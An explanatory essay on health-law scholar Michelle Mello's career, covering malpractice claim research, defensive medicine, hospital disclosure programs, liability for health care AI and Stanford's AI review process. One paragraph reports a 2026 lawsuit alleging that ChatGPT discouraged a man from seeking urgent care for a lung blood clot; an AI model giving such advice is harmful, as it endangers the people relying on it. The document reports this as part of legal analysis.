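# Michelle Mello: from malpractice research to the governance of AI in health care

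## Education, posts and fields of research

Michelle Mello is an American scholar of health law and a professor at Stanford University, with posts in the law school and the medical school's Department of Health Policy. She works in empirical health law, a field in which researchers measure how laws and lawsuits affect medical care and health, in addition to interpreting legal texts. According to her Stanford Law School faculty biography, *Michelle M. Mello*, she has written more than 250 articles on medical liability, vaccines and pharmaceuticals, research ethics, data privacy, the response to COVID-19 and artificial intelligence.

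Mello began working on AI late in her career, and it is now a large part of her work. She directs the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for AI (HEAL-AI) with Danton Char, a pediatric cardiac anesthesiologist and bioethics researcher. The lab reviews the ethics of AI tools that Stanford's hospitals are considering, and Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* describes how she and Char include a panel of patients in those reviews. She has also testified about health care AI before House and Senate committees.

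### Education

Mello earned her bachelor's degree at Stanford in 1993, with a double major in political science and applied ethics, the, latter of which she designed herself. She wrote her senior thesis on ethical justifications for guaranteeing everyone access to health insurance. In an interview for Stanford Law School's 2014 magazine profile, *Michelle Mello (BA ’93)*, she said of the thesis's themes, "It's still very much what I do." She traced her research to her undergraduate years and to an interest in what people owe one another and what government should do about poverty.

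Mello went to Oxford on a Marshall scholarship and earned an MPhil in comparative social research there in 1995. The curriculum vitae that Mello (2025) attached to her *Witness Disclosure Requirement*, a form for witnesses at House hearings, lists an Oxford thesis grant for work on do-not-resuscitate decisions, meaning decisions not to try to revive a patient whose heart stops. Her first article, in 1998, studied the ethics of resuscitation by comparing the attitudes of doctors and nurses at a British and an American teaching hospital.

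Mello received her PhD in health policy and administration from the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill in 1999. Her dissertation was about health maintenance organizations (HMOs) in Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers people over 65. An HMO receives a fixed payment for each member and manages the member's care within that amount. If HMO members see doctors less often than people in traditional Medicare, the plan may be holding down unnecessary care, or healthier people may have joined it. Researchers call the second possibility biased selection, and they must account for it before they can tell what effect the plan has. Mello published two articles on the problem, in 2002 and 2003. She also ran a course in statistical methods while she was a doctoral student.

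Mello earned a law degree in 2000 from Yale, where she was an editor of the *Yale Law Journal*. In 1999 the journal published her piece on how to allocate the risk of error in decisions to end life support.

Legal training teaches a scholar to work out which rule a court will apply, where the rule leaves room for argument, and what a better rule might look like. To find out whether the rule changes what doctors do, the scholar also needs data and a way to rule out other explanations. States that limit malpractice awards differ in many other ways from states that do not, so a simple comparison of their doctors can mislead, just as a simple comparison of HMO members can. A statistician without legal training can easily count every settlement as a proven error, or miss that a limit on awards covers only some kinds of loss.

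One of Mello's early articles, published in the *Wake Forest Law Review* in 2002, combined her two fields of training. It dealt with the use of statistical evidence to prove the standard of care in a malpractice case. In 2008, she and Kathryn Zeiler surveyed the field of empirical health law in the *Georgetown Law Journal*.

### How a malpractice case works

Much of what Mello later studied depends on how American malpractice cases work. These cases fall under tort law, under which an injured person can claim compensation from whoever wrongfully caused the injury.

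A malpractice case usually begins when a harmed patient consults a lawyer. Most of these lawyers work for a share of any compensation, so they turn away people whose likely compensation would not cover the cost of the case, including some with good grounds. If the lawyer accepts, a doctor in the relevant specialty reads the medical records and gives an opinion. The lawyer then makes a demand or files suit. The accused doctor or hospital notifies its liability insurer, which opens a file, hires defense lawyers and usually pays any compensation.

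To win, the patient has to prove four things, each as more likely than not:

- The doctor owed the patient a duty of care. Treating someone is normally enough to create one.
- The doctor breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, usually what a reasonable clinician in the same specialty would have done. Statutes seldom spell this out, so each side brings expert witnesses, and the experts often disagree.
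- The breach caused the injury. This can be the hardest part, because patients are often ill to begin with. A doctor who carelessly misses a tumor may owe nothing if the patient would have fared no better with a prompt diagnosis.
- The injury led to losses that money can compensate, such as medical bills, lost earnings or pain. Many states cap the amount for pain and other losses that have no price.

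The two sides exchange documents and question witnesses under oath, and the insurer keeps revising its estimate of the case's value. Most cases end before trial. Patients drop some, judges dismiss others, and insurers settle many of the rest, often on confidential terms and without anyone admitting fault. Only a small share reach a jury, and doctors win most of those.

Published court decisions cover a small and unusual share of malpractice disputes, so it is hard to judge from them how well the system works. Insurers' files on closed claims, meaning those that have ended by payment, verdict or abandonment, cover the ordinary cases too and contain medical records and expert opinions. Lawsuits also affect doctors who have never been sued. These doctors may order extra tests or avoid risky patients to lower their chances of being sued, a habit known as defensive medicine.

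### Harvard, 2000 to 2014

Mello joined the Harvard School of Public Health as an assistant professor in 2000 and became an associate professor in 2005 and a full professor in 2008. She was associate director of its Program in Law and Public Health for five years, then directed the program from 2006 until she left the school in 2014.

She arrived shortly before malpractice insurance became a national political issue. In 2003 she, David Studdert and Troyen Brennan described a "new medical malpractice crisis" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. She led a study of Pennsylvania, funded by the Pew Charitable Trusts, that produced articles on how hospitals behaved, whether specialists were leaving, and how doctors felt about their work. Studdert became her most frequent collaborator, and by 2014 they had written more than 50 articles together. One of these, a 2006 study of closed claims,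 compared payments with whether a medical error had occurred.

From 2008, a Robert Wood Johnson Foundation award supported Mello's research on how hospitals should respond to patients they have harmed, including programs that disclose errors and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. She also advised official bodies in Wyoming, Washington, New York and Oregon on malpractice reform, as well as the commission that advises Congress on Medicare.

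Alongside malpractice, Mello studied the contracts under which drug companies pay universities to run clinical trials, and she wrote about obesity, smoking and vaccination law. The Greenwall Foundation's *Michelle Mello, JD, PhD, MPhil* records a bioethics award for her project on ethical issues in the pharmaceutical industry. In 2013 the Institute of Medicine, now the National Academy of Medicine, elected her a member.

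### What an institutional review board does

Mello also sat on the school's institutional review board for all fourteen of her years at Harvard, and chaired it from 2006. This committee must approve and monitor the institution's research on human subjects. In the United States, federal regulations called the Common Rule require such review for federally funded research, and many institutions apply it more widely.

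A researcher who wants to test a treatment, interview patients or use identifiable medical records sends the board a plan before starting, although some low-risk studies qualify for an exemption or a quicker review. The Common Rule requires the board to have at least five members, including at least one from outside the sciences and at least one from outside the institution. The members check that the researcher has reduced the risks as far as a sound design allows, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits. They also look at how the researcher will choose participants, obtain their informed consent and protect their privacy. The board can approve the plan, require changes or reject it, and it can suspend a study that is under way.

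During these years, Mello studied tort law, which mostly applies after someone has been hurt, while also helping to run a system meant to prevent harm.

In her testimony to the Senate, *Facilitating Responsible Governance of Healthcare AI Tools*, Mello (2024) argued that regulation could make hospitals invest in their own reviews of AI tools, as the Common Rule had done for the ethical review of research. It is reasonable to guess that her experience chairing a review board shaped this view, but she did not mention it.

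### The move to Stanford

In June 2014 Stanford Law School (2014) announced that Mello would join its faculty that summer, with a joint appointment in the medical school. The dean, M. Elizabeth Magill, called the regulation of health care quality and financing one of the main challenges of the time and said the school had been assembling a team to work on it. John Donohue, a law professor there, singled out papers by Mello and her coauthors on error rates in malpractice cases, on hospitals' ability to shift the costs of errors to others, and on how much individual doctors and the systems around them each contribute to errors. Studdert, by then also at Stanford, expected her to help connect the law school to the rest of the university, especially the medical school.

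Mello moved to Stanford partly because of its work in empirical legal studies, for which she called it the most exciting place in the country, and partly because she hoped to interest law students in health careers. She had also never held a faculty post at a law school, and she told the school's magazine that after fifteen years she had grown "pretty distant from my roots in the law." She had mostly taught public health law and ethics to public health students at Harvard before she began teaching torts to law students in 2015.

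Her research also changed at Stanford. She began studying the ethics of data sharing, surveying clinical trial participants about their views on letting other scientists use their information, and she studied why universities take so long to agree on terms for exchanging data. She wrote with the Harvard law professor Glenn Cohen about medical privacy and large technology companies. For several years after the pandemic began, much of her writing dealt with stay-at-home orders, mask rules and vaccine mandates.

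### Steps into AI

An earlier version of Mello's *Curriculum Vitae*, with entries running into 2024, lists five major research interests, starting with the empirical analysis of health law and the control of communicable diseases. AI is not among them. The version she gave the House in August 2025 lists AI first. Her work had changed before the list did, since the earlier CV already includes several AI grants.

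Mello presents AI as a continuation. She told the Senate that she had studied patient safety, the regulation of health care quality and data ethics for over two decades, and that she applied this expertise when evaluating AI tools. Stanford Impact Labs' *Michelle Mello* similarly describes HEAL-AI as joining her research on patient safety, medical liability and data ethics. The main steps were these:

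- 2021: Mello, Studdert and three colleagues published an article in the *BMJ* on how US law would evaluate AI for COVID-19, the first in her bibliography with AI in its title. She also joined the faculty of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).
- 2022–23: HAI funded two of her projects, one on tort liability for harm from health care AI and one on the ethical problems of bringing AI into care. In 2023 she and Neel Guha wrote about ChatGPT and doctors' malpractice risk.
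- January 2024: Mello and Guha published an article on AI liability in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Stanford Health Policy's *Michelle Mello Testifies Before U.S. Senate on AI in Health Care* puts the number of tort cases they analyzed, on AI and on conventional software, at more than 800.
- February 8, 2024: She testified before the Senate Committee on Finance. By then she was already helping to review AI tools proposed for Stanford's hospitals.
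- 2024: The two grants behind HEAL-AI began, which makes this the best date for the lab's start. Stanford Impact Labs' *Healthcare AI* names the funders as Stanford Impact Labs itself and the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute. The institute's share was $1 million, and Stanford Health Policy's *Stanford Team Wins PCORI Funding Award to Build Ethical Assessment Process* mentions pilot work that was under way before the award. The lab's reports form one part of Stanford Health Care's wider review of whether an AI model is fair, useful and reliable, known as a FURM assessment.
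- September 3, 2025: Mello (2025), in *Supportive Structures for Healthcare AI Innovation and Adoption*, told a House subcommittee that a lack of trust was slowing the adoption of AI in health care.
- 2026: She published on insurers' use of AI and on a Utah pilot in which an AI agent renews prescriptions, both of which appear in Stanford HAI's *Michelle Mello*. STAT, a health news outlet, quoted her on May 27 in an article about the lab's patient panel, according to Stanford Law School's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* (2026). She also discussed rules for medical AI on a podcast from the health policy organization KFF, which Stanford Health Policy's *Guardrails for AI in Health Care* introduces.

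## Evidence from claim files and court decisions

### The 2006 closed-claim study

In the early 2000s, supporters of limits on malpractice lawsuits, including members of the Bush administration, blamed frivolous claims for rising health care costs. Plaintiffs' lawyers answered that they had no reason to take bad cases because they worked for a share of the compensation. Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had doctors read insurers' files to find out how many claims lacked merit and what happened to them.

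The researchers randomly sampled 1,452 closed claims from five insurers in four regions of the country. A doctor from the relevant specialty spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and first decided whether the patient had suffered any harm. If so, the doctor rated the evidence that a medical error had caused it, on a scale from 1 (little or no evidence) to 6 (virtually certain). A score of 4 meant a close call that leaned towards error, and the researchers counted any score of 4 or more as an error.

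The reviewers found no error in 37% of the claims that involved an injury. Their judgments compare with the outcomes as follows:

| Reviewers' judgment | Claims paid | Claims not paid |
|---|---|---|
| Injury caused by error | 653 | 236 |
| Injury without error | 145 | 370 |
| No injury | 6 | 31 |

Outcomes matched the reviewers' judgments in 73% of claims. Most mismatches disadvantaged the patient, since 236 claims with an error went unpaid and 145 without one were paid. The chance of payment rose at every step of the scale, from 19% at a score of 1 to 84% at a score of 6. Payments averaged $313,205 for claims without an error and $521,560 for claims with one.

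Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution. For every dollar of compensation, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and other overhead. Much of that came out of the patients' compensation if, as the researchers assumed, plaintiffs' lawyers kept 35% of each payment. Claims that involved no medical error accounted for at most 16% of total costs, so eliminating all of them would have saved fairly little.

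The results depend on the reviewers' judgments about error, which did not always agree. A second doctor read 10% of the files without knowing the first doctor's conclusions. Agreement on error was moderate, with a kappa score of 0.63, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. For missed or delayed diagnoses, the score was only 0.42. The reviewers also knew how each claim had ended, because removing this information from the files was impractical. Studdert and colleagues thought this probably made their estimate of the share of claims without error too high. It could also have made the system look more accurate than it was, if reviewers were more likely to find an error when they knew the insurer had paid.

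Critics of the tort system who want fewer lawsuits can cite the same numbers. More than a third of the injury claims involved no error, 28% of these brought a payment anyway, and insurers spent about $55,000 on average defending each one. But a claim without error is not necessarily frivolous, because patients often can't find out what happened to them until they make a claim and experts examine the records. From the table alone, I think critics who say the system compensates too few people have the stronger argument. The sample also leaves out everyone who never made a claim, and earlier research had found that most patients injured by negligence never sue. Studdert and colleagues concluded that lawmakers would gain more by speeding up valid claims than by discouraging bad ones.

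Studdert, Mello and three colleagues later used a much larger but less detailed source, a federal register of malpractice payments, in *Prevalence and Characteristics of Physicians Prone to Malpractice Claims* (2016). The data covered 66,426 claims paid on behalf of 54,099 doctors between 2005 and 2014. About 1% of all doctors accounted for 32% of the paid claims, and doctors with three paid claims had roughly three times the risk of another compared with doctors who had one. The register shows which doctors have repeated paid claims, which a sample of files can't do well, but it has no expert reviews of whether there was an error. Because it is organized by practitioner, the same method could not easily identify an AI tool that had contributed to paid claims against many doctors.

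### Court decisions about software

In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) used court decisions because claim files would have contained little evidence about recent AI tools. If claims still take about five years to close, the file on an injury from 2023 will typically close around 2028. Mello told Stanford's Scope blog that lawyers were strongly warning clients about AI liability, and that this could keep hospitals from doing things that would help patients. She and Guha wanted to know how much litigation there really was.

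They reviewed 803 cases and analyzed 51 decisions about physical injuries from AI or other software, in medicine and elsewhere. Their policy brief on the article, *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (2024), sorts the medical cases into three groups:

- Software that manages care or resources. In *Lowe v. Cerner*, the plaintiffs blamed a confusing screen in a drug-management program, which led doctors to think they had scheduled a medication when they had not.
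- Software that doctors consult when making decisions about a patient. Patients may sue the developer over the design, the doctor for relying on the output, or both.
- Software inside medical devices. In *Seargeant v. Orthopedic Associates Medical Clinic*, someone made a mistake while reprogramming an infusion pump, and the patient received a lethal dose of morphine.

Their main example of software in medical decisions is *Sampson v. HeartWise*, which the Alabama Supreme Court decided in 2023 (Justia reproduces the opinion as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*). Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went to a clinic for heart screening because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. The clinic ran several tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose software compared them with set protocols and labeled each one normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound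 as normal. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him in effect that he was healthy. He died of a congenital heart condition less than three weeks later, and his widow sued the clinic, its two doctors and HeartWise.

In Mello and Guha's account, the case against the doctors could go to trial on the allegation that they should have scrutinized the software's result or reached the right answer themselves. But the Supreme Court reversed only because the lower court had dismissed the negligence claims against the doctors without their asking it to. It did not decide whether a careful doctor would have questioned the report.

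HeartWise defeated the negligence claim, partly because its license left final decisions about patients to the clinic. The widow had also never alleged that the software's protocols were wrong, and her cardiology expert declined to criticize the program. He said that it suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have used it on a man of 29. The court let a fraud claim over HeartWise's advertising go forward. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, attributes the developer's escape from liability to the license, without mentioning the weakness of the evidence or the surviving fraud claim.

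### Why developers are hard to sue

A person injured by a product can often sue the manufacturer for a defective design. Such claims are harder to bring over software. Courts have traditionally thought of a product as a physical object, and one court, in a non-medical case, dismissed a design claim because algorithms are not products. Even where software counts as a product, most states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable and safer alternative design existed. For an AI model, a plaintiff can propose better training data or more validation, but then has to show that the change would have produced a different answer for this patient. Mello and Guha found that plaintiffs often failed because they could identify only the wrong output, not the flaw that caused it.

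Opacity also protects doctors from liability to some extent. A model may work well for most patients and badly for a few, and it is hard to prove that a doctor should have known a particular patient was one of the few. Federal law blocks certain state injury claims over some devices that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized.

Mello and Guha also found that courts did not appear to distinguish AI from conventional software. There are so few AI cases that judges have little to reason from except cases about conventional software, and many of the questions are the same, such as whether the program is a product and who had the final say. But a ruling about a simple program may end up governing a very different one. For example, HeartWise's software in *Sampson* sorted measurements by set rules, and people now cite the case in arguments about machine-learning tools that no one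 can inspect in the same way.

These decisions show how judges reason, which claim files mostly don't. But like other court decisions, they are an unrepresentative sample of claims. In the 2006 study, only 15% of claims ended in a verdict. Among injury claims that reached a verdict, 117 of 208 (56%) involved no error, compared with 37% of injury claims overall. Someone who read only the verdicts would have concluded that most malpractice claims were unfounded. The 51 decisions also can't show how often AI injures patients or leads to a payment, because nobody knows how many patients the software was used on, how many it hurt, or how many cases ended in a confidential settlement.

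In *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools*, the slides for a talk, Mello lists the scarcity of software claims as a reason for reassurance. That is reasonable reassurance about a hospital's risk of being sued, but it is weak evidence of safety because few negligent injuries of any kind become claims, as she also points out in the slides.

### Four factors and a missed sepsis alert

Because the court decisions gave only faint signals, Mello and Guha also identified which features of a tool raise or lower the risk of liability. They recommend that hospitals consider how likely the tool is to contribute to an error, how likely someone is to catch the error in time, how much harm it could do, and how likely an injured patient is to win compensation. The page of their brief that introduces this framework links to the 2006 closed-claim study as part of the earlier literature behind it.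 Mello therefore drew this connection herself, although she and Guha do not specify what they took from the study. My best guess is the factor on compensation, since that is what the claim files measured.

Mello's slides open with a teaching case that shows how the factors work. A hospital uses an AI tool, VitalSign, to detect early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every 15 minutes it scans 60 items in each patient's record and alerts the nurse if it predicts a risk of 25% or more. Nurses used to screen patients at the start of each shift, by observation and with a simpler, less accurate calculator. VitalSign sends no alert for Mr. Park, who is recovering from surgery and has unusual vital signs to begin with. By the time his nurse notices he is getting worse, he is severely septic, and he dies despite appropriate treatment.

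Mello presents the case as a set of questions, but her factors suggest some answers. A model's good average performance doesn't show much about how likely it is to err for patients like Mr. Park, whose baseline values differ from most people's. The model can also miss cases without malfunctioning, because of where the alert threshold is set. If its predictions are accurate, one in five patients with a predicted risk of 20% will develop sepsis, but the nurse will get no alert for them because 20% is below the threshold. Mello's sources of error also include clinicians' failure to follow a correct output and a tool that fits badly into their work.

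The chance to catch a mistake depends on how much time there is, how closely one step follows another, and whether anyone is in a position to notice. Sepsis leaves little time. The nurse could have seen that Mr. Park was deteriorating, but automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on computer output and miss its errors, makes this less likely. The bias tends to get worse as a tool gets better, because someone who has seen a hundred correct results has less reason to check the next one. In Stanford Health Policy's *Legal Risks and Rewards of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Mello describes this problem with generative AI, which usually works so well that users grow complacent. A missing alert is especially hard to catch because there is nothing on the screen to doubt. If the hospital let nurses drop the old screening when VitalSign arrived, it removed the most obvious backup.

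The potential harm is high and a death makes for a serious claim, but the prospects for compensation are much less clear. Mr. Park was already ill, and his family would have to show that he would have lived if someone had acted differently. The developer could reply that VitalSign outperforms the method it replaced, and that he might have died under the old system too. The nurse, the hospital and the developer could each blame the others. The hospital could not safely rely on the defense that other hospitals use the tool in the same way. Mello's slides cite a 2024 restatement of malpractice law, an influential summary by legal scholars, under which common practice can fall short of competent care.

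A tool can be dangerous without carrying much liability risk. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) reports a similar point from one of Mello's talks, that a poor, opaque model may draw fewer lawsuits than a better one that lawyers can understand. This seems to me the main weakness of the framework as a guide to safety. The first three factors track danger to patients, but the fourth can make a tool look safer for the hospital because injured patients would struggle to sue. A hospital deciding how closely to monitor VitalSign should give the fourth factor little weight.

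### Contracts and indemnity

Hospitals can settle some of these questions before anyone is hurt by negotiating indemnification clauses, in which one party promises to cover certain losses of the other. Mello and Guha suggest dividing these losses by cause, with the developer paying for errors in the model's output and the hospital paying for misuse or poor deployment. They also advise hospitals to require developers to carry enough insurance and to supply the information needed to check and monitor the tool. In her slides, Mello also recommends that hospitals record the tool's version, inputs and outputs, along with clinicians' reasons for accepting or rejecting its recommendations.

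Dividing losses by cause is difficult. If VitalSign missed Mr. Park because of its 25% threshold, the error could lie in the model or in how the hospital set it up, so the contract should probably name whoever chose the threshold. Even then, an indemnity protects the hospital only if the developer can pay.

Developers use contracts to shift liability onto users. When Mello spoke to Stanford's Scope blog in 2024, ChatGPT's terms ruled out its use for medical decisions and disclaimed liability for injuries. Mello noted that courts had historically refused to enforce such disclaimers when a product injured someone, but it is unsettled whether they will treat AI software as a product. Contract terms may still protect a developer, as in *Sampson*, where HeartWise's license helped the company against the patient's widow even though the patient had not signed it.

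Mello and Guha's advice assumed a buyer's market, with many developers competing for hospitals' business and data. That assumption may not hold for the most capable models. In *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*, Tanner (2026) quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, describing a "standoff" between health systems and leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and be responsible for them. Anderson said that providers remain the liable party in most states. He saw a possible shift in Utah, where Doctronic, a company testing AI-assisted prescription renewals, has bought malpractice insurance.

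### Cases and proposals through 2026

The case law has grown since Mello and Guha's review, without becoming much clearer. Alexander (2026), a lawyer who is wary of wider product liability, found relatively few decisions since early 2023 and no consensus among them. In social media litigation, a federal court let product liability claims proceed by looking at what the software's features did rather than whether they were tangible. Alexander doubted that this approach would last. The European Union adopted a directive in 2024 that treats software as a product, and a bill in Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would do the same in the United States.

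A suit filed in July 2026 raises the question in a case with no doctor between the software and the patient. Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from seeking urgent care for a blood clot in his lungs, according to The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* reports that he also accuses OpenAI of practicing medicine without a license. Unlike HeartWise, OpenAI can't point to a clinician who made the final decision.

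Jurors may blame a doctor for disagreeing with AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes experiments in which mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. When AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case, more than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Fewer did so after learning the AI's error rate. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier American experiments in which jurors were harsher on doctors who rejected AI advice. Mock trials may not predict real verdicts, and most claims never reach a jury. But insurers consider what a jury might do when they settle, so doctors may have a legal reason to defer to AI as well as the psychological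 one.

In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect doctors who use AI as intended, and for hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible when they require doctors to use a tool that causes harm. The association represents the people it wants to protect, but its argument about required tools is strong. In the sepsis case, the nurse did not choose VitalSign, set its threshold or decide what would happen to the old screening. Complete protection from liability would go too far, since it would also weaken a clinician's reason to check the patient rather than rely on the screen.

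Ueda, Ochiai and colleagues (2026) cite Mello and Guha in *Legal liability of physicians and new governance in the AI era*, a paper from Japan. They argue that developers may need to do more than state in the terms of use that the final judgment is the doctor's. Developers may also need to explain a tool's limits and what to do when doctor and AI disagree. The paper also proposes a fund or compulsory insurance that would pay injured patients quickly without proof of negligence, and settle afterwards who should bear the cost. Patients would then not have to look for a design defect. The scheme might also cut the overhead that Studdert and colleagues measured, depending on how often companies and hospitals later disputed who should pay.

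## Evidence from surveys, interviews and hospital programs

### A survey of defensive medicine

Claim files contain little information about defensive medicine, so Mello and her colleagues surveyed doctors by mail in May 2003, during Pennsylvania's malpractice insurance crisis. They chose six specialties where lawsuits are common: emergency medicine, general surgery, orthopedic surgery, neurosurgery, radiology, and obstetrics and gynecology. The 824 doctors who replied were about 65% of those surveyed. Studdert, Mello and colleagues published the results in *JAMA* in 2005 as *Defensive Medicine Among High-Risk Specialist Physicians in a Volatile Malpractice Environment*.

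Of these doctors, 93% said they practiced defensive medicine, and 92% said they ordered tests, performed procedures or referred patients to other doctors for defensive reasons. Among those who described their latest defensive act, 43% had used imaging that the patient did not clinically need. Of all the doctors surveyed, 42% had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for example by giving up trauma surgery or avoiding patients who had complex problems or seemed likely to sue.

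Doctors' own reports may overstate the problem, since many doctors in Pennsylvania were angry about their insurance premiums and wanted lawmakers to limit lawsuits. Those who felt most burdened by premiums did report more defensive medicine, but this could mean either that the pressure changed their practice or that it influenced their answers. Doctors also often order a scan for several reasons, which a survey can't separate. The results are good evidence that fear of lawsuits was widespread, but much weaker evidence of how much it changed care.

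In *National Costs of the Medical Liability System* (2010), Mello, Chandra and colleagues estimated that defensive medicine cost about $46 billion a year nationwide. They based this figure on studies of how liability pressure affects spending, and considered the evidence behind it weak.

### A survey about sharing trial data

In the 2010s, researchers and drug companies were debating whether to share clinical trial data with other scientists, and some feared that trial participants would object. For *Clinical Trial Participants' Views of the Risks and Benefits of Data Sharing* (2018), Mello, Lieou and Goodman surveyed 771 current and recent participants at three American academic medical centers, with a response rate of 79%.

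Fewer than 8% of respondents thought the risks of sharing data outweighed the benefits. 93% said they were very or somewhat likely to let university scientists use their own data, and 82% said the same of scientists at for-profit companies. Their most common worries were that sharing would discourage others from joining trials (37%), that companies would use the data for marketing (34%) and that someone would steal it (30%).

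People who distrust medical research rarely join trials, so the general public may be less willing to share. The survey was still useful because the debate was about trial participants, and others had been guessing at their objections.

### How a communication-and-resolution program works

Hospitals traditionally said little to patients after an injury, for fear that anything they admitted would help a lawsuit. A communication-and-resolution program replaces this silence with a set procedure:

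1. A clinician promptly reports the harmful event to the hospital's risk managers.
2. The doctor, often with coaching, tells the patient what the hospital knows so far, expresses sympathy and promises to return with more.
3. The hospital and its insurer investigate whether the care fell below the legal standard and whether this caused the harm.
4. Staff explain the findings to the patient, along with any changes the hospital will make to prevent a repeat.
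5. If substandard care caused the harm, the hospital apologizes and offers compensation without waiting for a claim. If not, it explains why it considers the care appropriate, and it may defend itself if the patient sues.

Such programs may not save money, because some patients who could sue don't know that anyone made a mistake. In *Disclosure of Medical Injury to Patients* (2007), Studdert, Mello and colleagues modeled what would happen if hospitals told these patients about mistakes, and concluded that the amount and cost of litigation would more likely rise than fall.

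Mello later studied real programs. Five New York City hospitals tried the approach in general surgery, and for 22 months their risk managers recorded what happened in each case. Mello and colleagues reported in *Case Outcomes in a Communication-and-Resolution Program in New York Hospitals* (2016) that staff talked with the patient about the event in 92% of the 125 cases, gave an explanation in 88% and apologized in 73%. The hospitals did much worse on compensation. Substandard care had caused harm in 30 cases, but the hospitals thought only nine of these warranted more than waiving the patient's bills, and they made an offer in just six.

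*Implementing Hospital-Based Communication-and-Resolution Programs* (2014), an earlier article about the same hospitals, found that they had become better at detecting and disclosing harmful events but had never fully carried out the compensation part of the program. Mello and her coauthors concluded that such programs need adequate staff and strong support from hospital and insurer leaders. The study had no comparison group, so it couldn't measure the program's effect on claims or costs.

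The evidence from Massachusetts is stronger. In *Outcomes in Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason for Optimism* (2017), Mello, Kachalia and colleagues followed cases at two academic medical centers and two community hospitals. The hospitals mostly followed the procedure. Only 9% of the events met the criteria for compensation, the median payment was $75,000, and 5% of events led to a claim or lawsuit.

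Kachalia, Mello and other colleagues compared trends in claims at the four hospitals, before and after the program began, with trends at similar hospitals that had no program. In *Effects of a Communication-and-Resolution Program on Hospitals' Malpractice Claims and Costs* (2018), they reported that new claims and legal defense costs improved at some of the hospitals. Other outcomes showed no significant change, and liability trends did not worsen at any of the four. Four hospitals are too few to settle the matter, especially since they had volunteered. But the increase in litigation that the 2007 model had forecast did not appear, which weakens one of the main reasons for keeping quiet.

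Moore, Bismark and Mello (2017) interviewed 30 injured patients and family members for *Patients' Experiences With Communication-and-Resolution Programs After Medical Injury*. Patients badly wanted to know what the hospital had done to prevent similar injuries, but 24 of the 30 said nobody had told them. A hospital that counted only conversations and payments could easily miss this failure.

In a 2014 Stanford Law School profile, Mello said the approach could be "transformative" but was hard to extend to hospitals with fewer resources, or to states where large jury awards are a greater danger. Her work on AI governance is similarly hard to apply on a large scale.

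### How Stanford reviews an AI tool

In her House testimony, Mello linked her AI reviews to her patient safety research but did not mention communication-and-resolution programs. The reviews take place before anyone is hurt and cover much more than the software. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024), whose coauthors include Mello and Char, describes the FURM assessment in detail.

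A review starts with a request from a clinician who sees a use for AI, a researcher who has built a model or a company that wants to sell one. Stanford's data science team also interviews staff and watches them work to find problems that AI might help with. Some tools don't get the full assessment. Nigam Shah, who helped develop the process, gave the example of AI that transcribes a Zoom meeting, according to *Stanford wields a ‘FURM’ test on AI* in Becker's Hospital Review.

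The assessment has three stages. In the first, the reviewers decide whether the tool is worth having. They define the problem and look for alternatives, simulate how much good the tool could do given the available staff, project its finances, and examine the ethics. The second stage covers technical requirements, training, and who will own the tool and its budget.

In the third stage, the team plans how to test and monitor the tool in use. Testing begins with a silent deployment, in which the model runs on real patients but staff don't see its output. With a sepsis model, for instance, the team could compare its predictions with patients' outcomes before any nurse relied on an alert. Staff then start using the tool, sometimes with random assignment so that the team can measure its effect. The plan also specifies when to update or retire the model.

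For the ethics part, the HEAL-AI Lab's ethicists interview the tool's developers, clinicians and patient representatives, and sometimes administrators and IT staff. They ask who is responsible if the model fails, whether it works equally well for different groups, whether anyone can audit it or switch it off, and what patients should know about it. They look especially for what Callahan and colleagues call "value collisions", where groups disagree about how the tool should work. The ethicists then suggest changes to the model or to the way staff will use it.

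A committee of hospital and medical school leaders meets monthly to read the reports and recommend which projects should advance. When Callahan and colleagues wrote, the team had enough staff to complete one assessment a month, working on two at a time, and aimed to bring three to five tools a year into use. They cite an estimate that integrating a single model into a hospital's work costs over $200,000, so an assessment that stops a poor project early could save a lot of money.

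### An example: screening for arterial disease

One of the first six tools reviewed was a model for detecting peripheral arterial disease, a narrowing of the arteries that often affects the legs. Many people learn they have the disease late, when some need an amputation. The model would estimate the risk for undiagnosed patients aged 50 or over. If the risk was above a threshold, an alert would prompt the patient's doctor to order a test that compares blood pressure at the ankle and the arm.

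To simulate the benefits, the data scientists assigned each outcome a value, with 1 for a healthy person who gets no treatment. A patient with moderate disease scored 0.85 without medication and 0.90 with it, while a healthy person who took the medication scored 0.95. A needless prescription therefore loses 0.05, as much as a correct one gains, so the follow-up test matters a great deal.

The simulation also showed that a better model would stop helping once the vascular specialists were seeing as many patients a day as they could, however many more the nurses referred. If doctors were ignoring too many alerts, having nurses handle them worked better, even with few nurses available.

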